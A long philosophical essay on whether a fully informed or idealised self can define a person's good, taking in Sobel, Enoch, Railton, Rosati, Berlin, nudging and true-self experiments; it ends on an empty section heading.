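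Pettigrew takes a harder case from the philosopher Krister Bykvist. You are deciding whether to marry, and you know that you will come to prefer whichever life you don't choose, married or single. If your later self's preferences are the standard, either choice will turn out to be wrong. You also can't settle the matter by asking which later self has more experience, because each would have lived only one of the two lives.

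Suppose that your married self would value marriage at 6 and single life at 8, while your single self would value single life at 3 and marriage at 5. If you have no preference now, and both future selves are equally close to you, Pettigrew's method compares the 6 with the 3 and recommends marriage. You would wish you had stayed single, but you would value your life more than your single self would have valued theirs. This is a sensible way to choose if the two selves' values can be measured on the same scale, but it considers how well each later self's life would go and doesn't treat either self as an authority on what you wanted all along.

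### Where the judge keeps some authority

An experienced person's judgment has the most authority when experience has taught them something relevant to what the novice already wants. A child who has just been sick from eating a whole bag of sweets knows better than his little sister how she will feel if she does the same, and she should listen to him if she wants to enjoy her afternoon. Even then, his advice is right because she wants a pleasant afternoon, so his judgment is good evidence of what would serve her wish rather than the standard for what she should want.

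Parents and olive-lovers have more limited authority. They can tell a novice how she is likely to feel if her tastes change as theirs did, but she can reasonably ask whether she wants that change. The addict and the man who took the murder pill have no authority on what is worth wanting, because the drug or pill would have produced their enthusiasm whether or not it was justified. In the marriage case, both later selves may be right about how married or single life feels, but that doesn't settle which life to choose.

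The woman considering a move to the farm should therefore ask the longtime resident what changed her mind. If the resident says the winter evenings turned out to be full of visitors, the woman can check that against her own wish for company. If the resident says she stopped needing company after the third winter, the woman has learned that she may change in the same way, and has to decide whether she wants to.

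## Can a fully informed self define what is good for a person?

The woman who is thinking of moving to the village doesn't know farm life. The longtime resident does, but she may have lost the tastes she arrived with. An improved version of the woman would start from the woman's own tastes and know both lives completely. If nothing could lead this improved self astray, we may be drawn to the constitutive claim that the farm is good for the woman *because* her improved self would want it for her.

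Most people who accept the claim are subjectivists about well-being, who think that things are good for you because you have a favourable attitude towards them, such as wanting them. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this is difficult to maintain because people want the wrong things. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. He also imagines that he would love pineapple but has never tasted it and doesn't want any. If actual desires determined what is good for a person, the marriage would be good for her and the pineapple would not be good for him.

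### From Sidgwick to Railton

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested a way to define what is good for a person by their desires while allowing for their ignorance. He proposed that something is desirable for you if you would desire it given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. A sighted man who has read all the medical facts about blindness has only the intellectual part of this forecast, because he doesn't know how being blind would feel.

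Sobel thinks Mill's competent judges inspired theories of this type, though Mill's judges were other people and Sidgwick's judge is the person whose good is in question. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a process, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, that might bring someone closer to the position of Sidgwick's judge. The person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts as vividly as possible and sees which of their desires survive.

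*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) shows how the requirements for a fully informed self accumulate. Knowing about one option may not be enough, because you have to compare it with the others. You also have to be able to understand what you learn. To choose between two films, you may need to know how each would affect you, and only someone who has watched them knows that. Finally, you have to reason well about how to get what you want. A self that met all these requirements would have lived every life open to you and would have a better mind than yours.

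A fully informed self may want things that have little to do with what is good for the actual person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving complicated theorems. That self would want to spend the evening on a hard problem, which is a poor guide to how the labourer should spend his. An informed self may also not want something that would be good for the actual person. A trial fortnight on a farm would be good for the woman in the city, but her informed self has no wish for one because she already knows what farms are like. If what is good for you were whatever you would want for yourself once you knew everything, it would never be good for you to learn anything.

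Peter Railton avoided both problems in 1986 by having the informed self advise the actual person instead of choosing for itself. In his formula, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. The woman's informed self can want her to spend a fortnight on the farm because she doesn't know what it's like, and the labourer's informed self can leave the theorems out of its advice.

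| What makes something good for you | A case the formula handles | A case that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| You want it. | Ice cream in a flavour you know and like | A strong drug whose long-term effects you don't know |
| You would want it if you knew all about it. | The drug | Two films, which you can't compare without knowing how each would affect you |
| You would want it for yourself if you had experienced every life open to you and reasoned well. | The films | A trial visit to the farm |
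| Your informed self would want you, as you are, to want it. | The visit | An informed self who doesn't wish you well |

Shemmer raises the problem in the last row. If John wants his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, this shows what would suit John. Likewise, an informed self who wanted leisure for herself and hard work for the actual woman would only be revealing her own preferences. So the theory needs an informed self who cares about the woman. But caring about someone means wanting what is good for her, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer tries a weaker condition, that the informed self must be able to justify her advice to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. He concludes that the only coherent version of Railton's view doesn't match what we ordinarily think is good for people.

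Railton's defenders could ask the informed self to suppose that she is about to turn back into the actual woman, with her ignorance and limits. This answers the worry that she might advise out of spite, because she would be choosing for her own future and wouldn't need to be kind to anyone else. But someone about to lose most of her abilities may not judge calmly what life without them is worth.

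### Two intuitions that pull apart

The philosopher Don Loeb, who criticised full-information theories in 1995, traced their appeal to two intuitions. One is that a person's good must connect with something that moves her. If nothing about opera could ever engage you, however well you got to know it, it's hard to see how an evening at the opera could be good for you. The other is that informed motives are better than uninformed ones. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of someone about to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. His desire to drink what is in the glass rests on a false belief, so it doesn't show that drinking it would be good for him.

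*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes a similar point about morality. If disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, you could never be mistaken, and you would gain nothing by thinking further. The same would be true of a woman whose present desires defined her good, and she couldn't sensibly wonder whether the farm would suit her.

Norlin (1995) explains how a person's response can set the standard and still be wrong by comparing full-information theories with a common account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Colour then depends on how things look, yet you can easily mistake the colour of a scarf under a streetlamp. The comparison is helpful, but carrying the scarf into daylight doesn't change your eyes, whereas living through every possible life would change almost everything about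 the woman. The more she learns, the better her motives satisfy Loeb's second intuition, and the less certain it is that they are still connected with what moves *her*.

### Enoch's watch

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what entitles a subjectivist to improve the judge. His main example against the constitutive claim, as Sobel presents it, is a watch. If you want your watch to tell you the time, you should keep the battery charged and have the mechanism cleaned, because there is a correct time and a neglected watch may not show it. But if the reading on your watch *determined* the correct time, the battery would no longer matter, because "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading".

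1. It makes sense to improve a judge if there is some fact that the judge might otherwise get wrong.
2. On the constitutive claim, nothing is good for a person until the judge's preference makes it so.
3. So someone who accepts the claim can't say that the improvements make the judge better at finding out what is good.
4. No other reason for the improvements fits with subjectivism.
5. So subjectivists must either let actual desires decide, bad marriages included, or admit that informed preferences are only evidence of a good that doesn't depend on them.

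Enoch's argument depends mostly on step 4, which he defends by examining the other reasons people have given for relying on informed desires. A subjectivist might say that informed desires give the right answers about marriages and pineapples. Enoch grants that they may, but replies that one could construct many theories that fit the same cases, and that adding conditions until the answers look right is ad hoc. David Lewis, an American philosopher, suggested that we already treat informed desires as authoritative, since people who aren't sure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe there is something to discover, and that this belief explains the practice even if it is false. He allows one exception, for subjectivists who say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer informed desire as a replacement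 for it. Sobel points out that this exception is large, because Brandt, Railton, Williams and Lewis all meant their theories in roughly that spirit.

He also doubts that anyone adopted these theories to get convenient answers. Critics have long complained that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. Someone looking for a theory to support the answers they already had would choose one whose results were easier to predict.

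Sobel's main reply is that the improvements do track a fact, but not one about value. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, you would let her clear her palate between flavours and make sure she was equally hungry for each and hadn't just brushed her teeth. You could run the test blind, so that even the person who designed it didn't know which flavour was ahead. You can take all these precautions without assuming that she has a correct favourite apart from her own liking. They give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and her favourite is then whichever she likes best. Information about different lives is supposed to work in the same way. A desire that rests on a false impression is, in a sense, a desire for something else. For example, the woman with the high school sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which she can't have with him.

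This answers the watch argument, because it gives subjectivists a reason to inform the judge without assuming that anything is good independently of her desires. It doesn't justify every proposed improvement. Calmness and quick reasoning might make the woman a more impressive judge without making her idea of the farm more accurate. Sobel notes that Williams required only that the judge have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she be able to imagine accurately. Sobel also accepts that this argument no longer supports an improvement if it can't deliver a perfect forecast.

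Enoch also argues that subjectivists already have a reason to prefer actual desires. Railton wanted to avoid any account of a person's good that was "intolerably alienating" to that person, and Enoch thinks that only her actual desires connect it with her as she is. Sobel finds this implausible. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and don't feel alienated by the thought that they might enjoy a restaurant they had never heard of. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, Sobel thinks, it already suits them. Enoch maintained his objection in his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel seems right about butter pecan, but trying a spoonful doesn't change your tastes, and five years on a farm may.

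### Doing without the improved self

Some subjectivists think they can explain mistaken desires, such as those for a bad marriage or a glass of petrol, without appealing to a better-informed self. On Donald Hubin's view, as Sobel describes it, only the things a person actually wants for their own sake count toward what is good for them. Ron, who had pneumonia and asked for the wrong medicine, already wanted to recover, so we can say he needed the other medicine without asking what a better-informed Ron would want. If he is disappointed by what he gets, that is evidence that he never wanted it for its own sake, but the disappointment doesn't make this true.

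Enoch asks Hubin why some desires should count and others should not. In Ron's case, the answer is simple, because he wanted the wrong medicine only as a means.

Eden Lin defends a view of this kind without accepting it himself. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, describes an earlier paper in which he argues that subjectivists needn't appeal to the attitudes people would have if they were fully informed or fully rational. Suppose a man eats mussels without knowing that they are bad. He gets something he wanted, but then spends two days in bed, unable to do anything else he wanted. His actual desires are enough to explain why the meal was bad for him. Similarly, the man who has never tasted pineapple doesn't want any now, but if he eats some he will actually like it, and that liking makes it good for him.

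To say this about the pineapple, we have to count attitudes that a person doesn't have yet, and those can depend on what he does. So subjectivists who do without an informed self still have to deal with the person who will prefer single life if he marries and marriage if he stays single. Lin raises this problem in his work on reasons for action, proposes a solution, and extends it to some theories that use improved selves. He rejects subjectivism, though, because he thinks nearly all versions of it have implausible implications about the well-being of newborn babies.

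People who live under oppression seem to be the best case for idealising people's attitudes, since they may learn to want only what their circumstances allow. Many subjectivists would discount such desires because people didn't form them autonomously. In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Lemaire (2020) argues against erasing or replacing people's attitudes in this way. He holds that subjectivists who don't idealise can still explain why an oppressed person's well-being shouldn't consist only in getting what she has adapted to want. Dale Dorsey thinks that subjectivism requires some idealising, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose, and that both supporters and opponents of idealising have overlooked how different its roles can be.

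Even a fully informed person may also want something that is bad for her. A woman might know exactly what giving a kidney to a stranger involves and still want to do it, though it may be good for the stranger and bad for her. Mill left moral feelings out of his test, and Sobel says that later theorists have also counted only some informed desires towards a person's own good. They have found it hard to say which ones. They can't simply choose the desires that aim at her own good, because that would rely on the idea they are trying to define.

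### Living every life at once

In 1994, fifteen years before he answered Enoch, Sobel had also criticized full-information theories. He argued that you can judge some lives only by experiencing them, but that experiencing one life may prevent you from experiencing another as you otherwise would. Someone who has kissed several people, for example, can no longer find out what a kiss is like for someone who has never kissed anyone. An informed self who lived through one life after another would have the same problem on a larger scale. The order in which she lived the lives would affect what she thought of them, because a quiet winter on the farm feels different after ten years in an office than it does after ten years at sea.

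One way to avoid this is to give her amnesia after each life and restore all her memories at the end. Sobel raised four objections to this kind of informed self.

- Her outlook would change over time, like anyone's, so there would be many informed selves with different opinions. If the one who corresponds to the woman at thirty recommends the farm and the one who corresponds to her at fifty recommends the city, it isn't clear which of them defines her good.
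- Remembering a life differs from living it. When all her memories return together, she looks back at the farm as someone who also remembers a hundred other lives. It may seem unbearably small to her, although it never seemed so while she was there.
- The whole process might drive her mad. We could insist on an informed self who stays sane, but perhaps nobody who resembled the actual woman would.
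- She might think that the actual woman would be better off dead. People sometimes feel this way when they imagine living with severe brain damage, and the informed self might see an ordinary human mind in a similar light. Her pity would come from the contrast with her own abilities, and might have little to do with how good the woman's life is.

Connie Rosati, whose 1995 paper Norlin reviews, doubts that anyone could fairly compare very different lives. The same person can taste liquorice and peach ice cream and compare them. Comparing a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness is harder, because you have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either one fully. The obtuse life, for instance, is comfortable partly because you don't notice what you are missing. An adviser who could enter completely into both lives would need to have no personality of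 her own, and so would have no basis for preferring one to the other.

These objections seriously damage Sobel's later defence, which justifies the improvements by saying that they provide a perfect forecast. He acknowledges this damage in 2009 and postpones answering the older objections, but still regards informed-desire theories as the best available. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that the ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that there couldn't be one. He adds that a theory could require less, for instance that a person know everything she is *capable* of knowing.

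Requiring less information is sensible, but the standard then depends on how much is required. Loeb objected that if full information means the science of a person's own day, what is good for her implausibly depends on that science. A man who took up smoking in 1900 could have read everything then known about it and still wanted to smoke. It would be strange to conclude that smoking was good for him until researchers connected it with lung cancer.

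Subjectivists could also accept that some comparisons have no answer. The word "bald" is useful even though some heads are borderline cases, and similarly there may be no fact about which of two very different lives would be better for someone. This reply is reasonable and greatly weakens Sobel's demand for a perfect comparison. It is also disappointing, because people want an ideal adviser for hard choices, such as between the farm and the city, and seldom need one for obvious choices, such as between a good marriage and drinking petrol.

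### Why should she listen?

Rosati has another objection, which applies even if somebody could hold all the experiences together. She thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and an informed self might care about quite different things. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and doesn't see how uncomfortable this makes them. Her informed self has to empathise with them to understand their discomfort, and might then want her to stop. But the actual woman has no empathy, so she may not be moved by what an empathetic version of her would want. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and is told that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order the chocolate pie.

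According to Shemmer, Rosati isn't sure how much this proves. The informed self needn't be the same person as the woman in the ordinary sense. Rosati allows that the woman can still treat the informed self's verdict as authoritative if its standpoint addresses the concerns that made her look for better advice. But Rosati worries that becoming informed might also give the informed self traits that nobody ought to defer to.

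People follow advice from experts who are very unlike them, so the informed self's being different can't be the whole problem. She could also explain her advice. She might tell the tactless woman that her friends have begun to avoid her, and the woman may well care about that. But then the advice is good because the woman wants to keep her friends, and the informed self has only pointed out a fact. If the informed self can say only "I would want you to stop", she gives the woman no reason that the woman can recognise, and it is hard to see why a hypothetical person's wish should bind her. Shemmer gives an example of this problem, in which an informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require, and now wants the actual person to convert as well. Converting would be unreasonable from the actual person's standpoint, even after hearing about the informed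 self's conversion.

### A parliament of possible selves

Writers on extrapolated volition have proposed an answer to several of Sobel's objections. They would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different moments in her life and developing in different ways, rather than send one self through every life. Some of these versions would then sit in a parliament, where they would trade with one another and vote on what the actual person should do. A member who cares a lot about living near the sea and little about money could give way on money to get support for living near the sea.

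The parliament lets the many voices reach a decision. No member has to live more than one life, so nobody needs amnesia, and Sobel's worries about restored memories and madness no longer apply in their original form. The proposal also aims for less than Railton's. Its defenders treat the result as evidence about what the person values, which a machine could use without treating the vote as infallible.

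Sobel's fourth objection still applies, because every member of the parliament may have grown so far beyond the actual woman that they all pity her. It might help to give them accurate predictions of how she would feel in each situation and to have them set aside the contrast with their own lives. A member who would be bored by an evening of cards with the neighbours could then see that it would delight the actual woman. The objection about experience also still applies in a weaker form, since no member has lived the others' lives and each may undervalue what she has missed.

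Someone also has to decide who gets a seat in the parliament, and that decision can change the result. Suppose there are a hundred members. Some develop from the woman as she is today, and 70 per cent of these favour the farm. The rest develop from the woman as she was ten years ago, when she had just moved to the city and loved it, and only 20 per cent of these favour the farm. With fifty seats for each group, the farm gets 35 + 10 = 45 votes and loses. If today's woman gets eighty seats and her younger self twenty, the farm gets 56 + 4 = 60 votes and wins, although nothing about the farm or the woman has changed. Careless selection could cause a worse problem. If most of her possible developments would end in madness, a parliament chosen at random would consist mostly of mad people.

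Treating the parliament's vote as evidence makes such errors tolerable, as an imperfect sample is to a pollster. But it also gives up the claim that the vote constitutes the woman's good. A pollster knows what she is trying to measure, and Enoch could fairly ask what the vote is evidence of. If it is evidence of the woman's good, something other than the vote must determine what is good for her.

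### Who decides what counts as an improvement?

The parliament's members may disagree even after they have learned everything. Suppose two versions of the woman read the same books and live the same lives, but in a different order. One begins with a hermit's memoir, comes to love solitude and finds company tiring from then on. The other begins with a year spent nursing a sick friend, and when she later reads the memoir, she thinks the hermit selfish. Both end up with the same facts, but what they learned first shaped how they interpreted the rest, and they could go on disagreeing permanently.

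A subjectivist needs to say which ways of developing are improvements and which are distortions. He can't say that an improvement is whatever brings a person closer to her true values, because he defines her true values as the ones she would have after improving. Full information doesn't solve the problem, because facts alone don't settle how far to trust a strong intuition that conflicts with a simple principle, or whether people judge better when they are calm than when they are in love. Someone who insists on calmness has already taken a view about which feelings deserve attention. A mind that could hold all the facts would also have to be vastly larger than a human one, so it is doubtful that its preferences would show what a human should want.

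The woman's improvement could instead follow her present views about how to improve herself, which are at least her own. If she trusts long walks and old friends more than books, her improved self could develop that way. But she may be as torn about whom to trust as she is about the farm, and her views might be mistaken. A man raised in a sect may sincerely believe that outsiders' books corrupt the mind, and if his views govern the procedure, his "informed" self will never read them.

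The reply that he wouldn't think so if he were better informed relies on his improved views about how to improve himself, and we can't identify those views until we know which procedure to use. A club would have the same problem if it tried to elect its chairman by whatever method the chairman prefers. It also isn't enough for the person who comes out of a procedure to approve of it, because the pill that makes people approve of murder could pass that test.

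The procedures might all lead to the same conclusion, so that almost any version of the woman who thought hard enough about the farm would reach it, whatever she read first. Nobody knows whether they would, though they probably do for some questions but not others. Hardly any of her possible selves will want her to spend her life in pointless pain, for example. If she were drawn to something that nearly all of them rejected, she would have an excellent reason to think again, even if they agreed about nothing else.

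It can also be a mistake for her to wait for their verdict. Suppose her informed self has all the facts about the farm and the city but hasn't decided which she prefers. Asking what she would prefer if she had all the facts won't help, because she already has them. At some point, some version of her has to decide without an even better version to copy. Some philosophers attracted to the constitutive claim have concluded from this that a person's possible selves are better seen as advisers, whom she can follow or ignore, and that she partly decides who she is by choosing. On this view, it would be too passive for her to wait for her improved selves to tell her what she values.

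Taken too far, this freedom to choose would let people dismiss criticism too easily. A gambler whose improved selves all beg him to stop can't escape their criticism by announcing that he has chosen to be a gambler if he also wants to keep his house and his children's respect, because they are reminding him of things he already cares about. The freedom to choose is more plausible when the improved selves disagree and each can claim to have developed from something in him.

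### What the constitutive claim can still explain

The claim is most convincing for simple tastes, such as a taste in ice cream. If a woman picks butter pecan over peach in a perfectly fair test, it would be silly to say that she likes peach better. But the test works because her palate is already disposed to respond more warmly to pecan before she tastes either, just as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it. The imagined tasting reveals a fact about the actual woman, which is why Sobel can say that the flavour already suits her.

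Trying out a whole life may change the preferences a person uses to judge it. There are then facts about what each of her many possible successors would prefer, and these needn't add up to one fact about her. A subjectivist can pick one successor and define the person's good by that successor's preferences, but he has to justify the choice. If he says that this successor best serves what the actual person cares about, then the actual person's concerns are the standard and the successor is a well-informed guide to them. If he says that this successor sees more clearly what is worth wanting, then he is treating her preferences as fallible evidence of what is good for the person, not as what defines it.

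So an informed self can correct the woman about much, including how lonely the village is and whether she would enjoy the work. She may also discover that she likes things she had never thought of wanting. But if nothing in the woman settles how much company matters to her compared with quiet, her informed self can't report a ranking of the two any more than the robot that studied her past choices could. The ranking doesn't exist yet, and the woman will have to make it.

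## May anyone act on what a wiser you would want?

Suppose that this time the woman's improved self, who has lived both lives, would want her to move to the farm and has no doubts about it. Suppose also that a friend knows this. He can tell her, but knowing it doesn't give him the right to give notice on her flat without her consent, even if she would thank him in five years.

### Berlin's "real self"

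In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first given as a lecture at Oxford in 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin explains how people lose sight of this difference. He distinguishes negative liberty, which you have to the extent that other people don't interfere with what you do, from positive liberty, which you have to the extent that you are your own master. These sound almost the same, but people can also feel mastered by their own cravings, as Harsanyi's smoker Jack might, and so they come to think of a higher self that ought to rule and a lower self that ought to obey.

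This does little harm while Jack is talking about himself. It becomes dangerous when somebody else claims to speak for his higher self. Berlin describes a series of steps, which the woman's friend might take like this:

1. I know better than she does what is good for her.
2. If she were as rational and well informed as I am, she wouldn't resist me.
3. So her real self already wants the farm, although she doesn't know it.
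4. So if I make her move, I am carrying out her own will, and she is still free.

Berlin thinks the first two steps can be true. He accepts that it is sometimes right to coerce people for a goal they would pursue if they were more enlightened, such as justice or public health. He calls the third step a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what she would choose if she were someone else as what she is choosing now. A person who forces her to move may have a good reason, but he has to offer it as a reason for using force. If he says that her real self agreed, there no longer seems to be any force to justify. Berlin adds that people have expanded the real self to include a church, a nation or a class, which can then overrule its members in the name of their own freedom.

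The constitutive claim makes the third step easier to take. If the improved self's preference makes it *true* that the woman wants the farm, her friend can say that she wants it even as she tells him she doesn't. On the evidential claim, he has only evidence of what she wants, and her protest is evidence too. This problem is less serious for Railton and most other ideal advisor theorists, since they define what is good for a person rather than what she wants. They can agree with Berlin that it may be wrong to force something good on her.

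Some claims about what people really want are harmless. Ron's doctor could say that Ron really wanted to recover, and Ron would have confirmed it if asked. But nobody can ask the woman's "real self" anything. If her friend dismisses every objection as coming from her lower self, nothing she says can show him he is wrong.

### Mill's two positions

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill lets experienced judges decide which pleasures are better, but he does not let them overrule people who choose badly. He had argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for his own good. Other people may reason with him and warn him. Mill's reason, which Berlin quotes, is that the mistakes a person makes "against advice and warning" do much less harm than letting others constrain him for what they take to be his good.

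The two positions mostly fit together. Mill's judges can say which of two pleasures is better, but they don't know the particular man they would be overruling, and he may no longer be able to enjoy the better one. Mill's test also needs people who have tried different lives. If officials made everyone live in the country, eventually nobody could compare country life with city life.

They fit less well when overruling someone would clearly make him happier. Berlin says Mill confuses two ideas. One is that coercion is bad in itself, although it can prevent something worse. The other is that people discover the truth and develop independent characters only where they are free. Berlin doubts the second idea, which is a claim about history. He thinks love of truth and fiery individualism have grown at least as often in strict communities, such as those of the Scottish Calvinists. If Berlin is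 right, Mill can't count on freedom always producing the characters he admires.

Mill could answer that even if some people would benefit from being overruled, nobody can reliably pick them out. This is a good reason not to give officials the power to overrule people, because officials make mistakes and rarely have to live with the results. It is a weaker reason to deny that power to a judge who hardly ever makes mistakes. To object to that judge, Mill would need to claim that frustrating someone's will is bad in itself, which is hard to fit with his view that only pleasure and freedom from pain are worth having for their own sake.

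### "As judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to find a way of helping people that neither Mill nor Berlin would have reason to object to. In *Nudge* (2008), they recommend steering people towards better choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any. Their stated aim is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

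Thaler and Sunstein give the example of a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. The director could arrange the food in the way she thinks best for the customers, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein reject the second as incoherent, because what customers choose depends on how she arranges the food. She has to put something at the front, they argue, so she may as well choose fruit. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines this example closely.

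The director does have to put something at the front. But if the customers have no settled preference between fruit and cake, it is unclear which of their own judgements makes the fruit better. Thaler and Sunstein come closest to answering this when they describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. No customer has all of these, so "themselves" in the test seems to mean idealised versions of the customers, and the director has to guess what those versions would say.

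Sugden pressed this point in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* and argued that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of the test. In his view, as he explains in a reply to Sunstein, the book would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either one. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, accepts that the test contains some ambiguity and separates three kinds of case:

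- The person already has a clear preference, and the nudge helps her satisfy it. A signpost does this for someone who is looking for the station.
- The person has a problem with self-control, and the nudge helps her overcome it.
- The person would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself shapes what she prefers afterwards.

The test works well for the first kind. It can work for the second if the person agrees that she has a problem, as Jack did when he went to a doctor. For the third, the planner can't use it to decide what to do. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If she had started in a different plan, she would have been content with that one. Whichever plan her employer picks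 will pass the test, just as Deborah would have been glad of whichever child she had.

### Is there a rational chooser inside?

Infante and colleagues see a bigger problem than an ambiguous phrase. They criticise a method they call preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have preferred without them. They argue that this pictures each person as a rational agent who knows what they want but is trapped inside a psychological shell, which is subject to hunger and distraction. But economists have no account of how this inner agent thinks, and assume that it is rational.

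One of their examples is an experiment by Thaler, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch. The researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Students in both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, yet the median value placed on the mug was $7.12 among sellers and $3.12 among choosers. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but it is unclear whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

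In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. For any given delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Hunger could have distorted the afternoon choices, as an economist might say, but it could equally be that workers choosing after lunch thought too little about how hungry they would be. Infante and colleagues say the inconsistency doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the more rational choice.

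They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two energy companies sell identical electricity and someone pays more because the tariffs are confusing, we can reasonably assume she would rather pay less. We can rank the tariffs by price, but we have no similar way to rank a mug against money. Even with perfect information and unlimited time to think, the student with the mug might be fonder of it because it is hers.

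*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. The paper argues that an account based on structural rationality doesn't need an inner agent. An economist can notice that a person's preferences conflict and ask what a consistent set would look like, without assuming that an agent inside that person already holds it.

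This is a good answer to the complaint about psychology, and it works whenever only one consistent set of preferences is plausible. But a student could consistently value the mug at $3 or at $7. Consistency alone doesn't determine which value is hers, so an economist who picks one may be choosing for her while believing that he has discovered her preference.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, another of their targets, shows that someone can accept purified preferences and still worry about acting on them. He endorses purification as a way for economists to measure welfare, but has serious reservations about nudging as a policy. In their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

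### Whose values does the "true self" have?

People outside economics also talk about what someone wants "deep down". Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied how they decide what that is. In the first of three studies, 130 people read about individuals who had changed, for instance by becoming a better or worse father, and judged whether each change came from the person's true self. They were more likely to say it did when the change was for the better.

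In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. Each participant read about four good changes, four bad ones and four morally neutral ones, such as a change of taste in computers. They attributed each change to the person's true self, to a "surface self" made up of things learned from society or others, or to neither. On average, they traced 2.7 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.1 of the bad ones and 1.5 of the neutral ones. So they leaned towards the view that everyone is good deep down, but didn't fully hold it. The pattern disappeared in the story about a romantic partner and reversed in the one about a boss.

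In the second study, liberals and conservatives rated changes that one side or the other would welcome. Some of the people they read about went from sexist to egalitarian or from greedy to generous, and others from atheist to religious or from unpatriotic to patriotic. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling for the change. Lee and Feldman found these averages on a nine-point scale:

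| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The original study, with 201 participants, found the same pattern, but it was much weaker. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in answers a factor explains after allowing for the others, was 0.04 in the original and 0.35 in the replication. In the first study, it fell from 0.39 in the original to 0.20 in the replication on the question with three choices. Both effects appear to be real, but their size is less certain.

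The third study, described in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), tested whether people identify the true self with reason or with feeling. Some participants read about a man who felt distaste for homosexual behaviour but concluded on reflection that it was acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but concluded on reflection that this was wrong. Liberals tended to count the accepting belief as part of the true self but not the disapproving one, and conservatives tended to do the reverse. If people identified the true self with reflection, both groups would have counted both men's beliefs as part of it.

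This is awkward for the view, popular among philosophers, that a desire is truly yours if you want to have it. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, imagines Sandra, a heroin addict who wishes she didn't crave the drug. Her wish is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about her own desires, and most of us would say that her craving isn't part of her true self. In his reversed case, Sandra feels a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it, because all her friends use the drug. If her second-order desire determined which feelings were truly hers, the aversion would not be, but people tend to think that it comes from her true self.

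Knobe also describes a case in which neither desire is obviously good or bad. Sandra stays up at night reading about one subject, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study another. Knobe reports that most people see the unreflective desire as part of her true self. He reports this in a blog post without sample sizes or figures, so it deserves less weight than the replication. If the finding holds up, people who seem to respect someone's reflection may just be agreeing with its conclusion.

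Someone who claims to know what the woman truly wants should therefore be suspicious of his claim if it matches what he would have wanted for her anyway. A friend who loves the countryside may notice how happily she talks about her grandmother's orchard and conclude that deep down she is a country person, while a friend who loves the city may hear the same stories and conclude that she is nostalgic. Each could ask himself whether the same evidence would convince him if it suggested a wish he disliked. Each could also make a prediction that might turn out false, for example that she will choose the farm even after seeing the winter bus timetable.

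The experiments leave open whether anyone can know another person's hidden wishes. Participants read a few lines about strangers who were supposed to differ from them in almost every way, so they had little to go on except their own values, while a friend of twenty years would have much more. The experiments also leave open whether people are right to prefer the good side of someone's inner conflict. In one story, Jim believes in racial discrimination, sometimes feels drawn towards equality, and wishes he didn't. He hasn't asked for our help. We may still be right to encourage the feeling, but the honest reason is that equality is better than discrimination.

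### Asking, guessing and overruling

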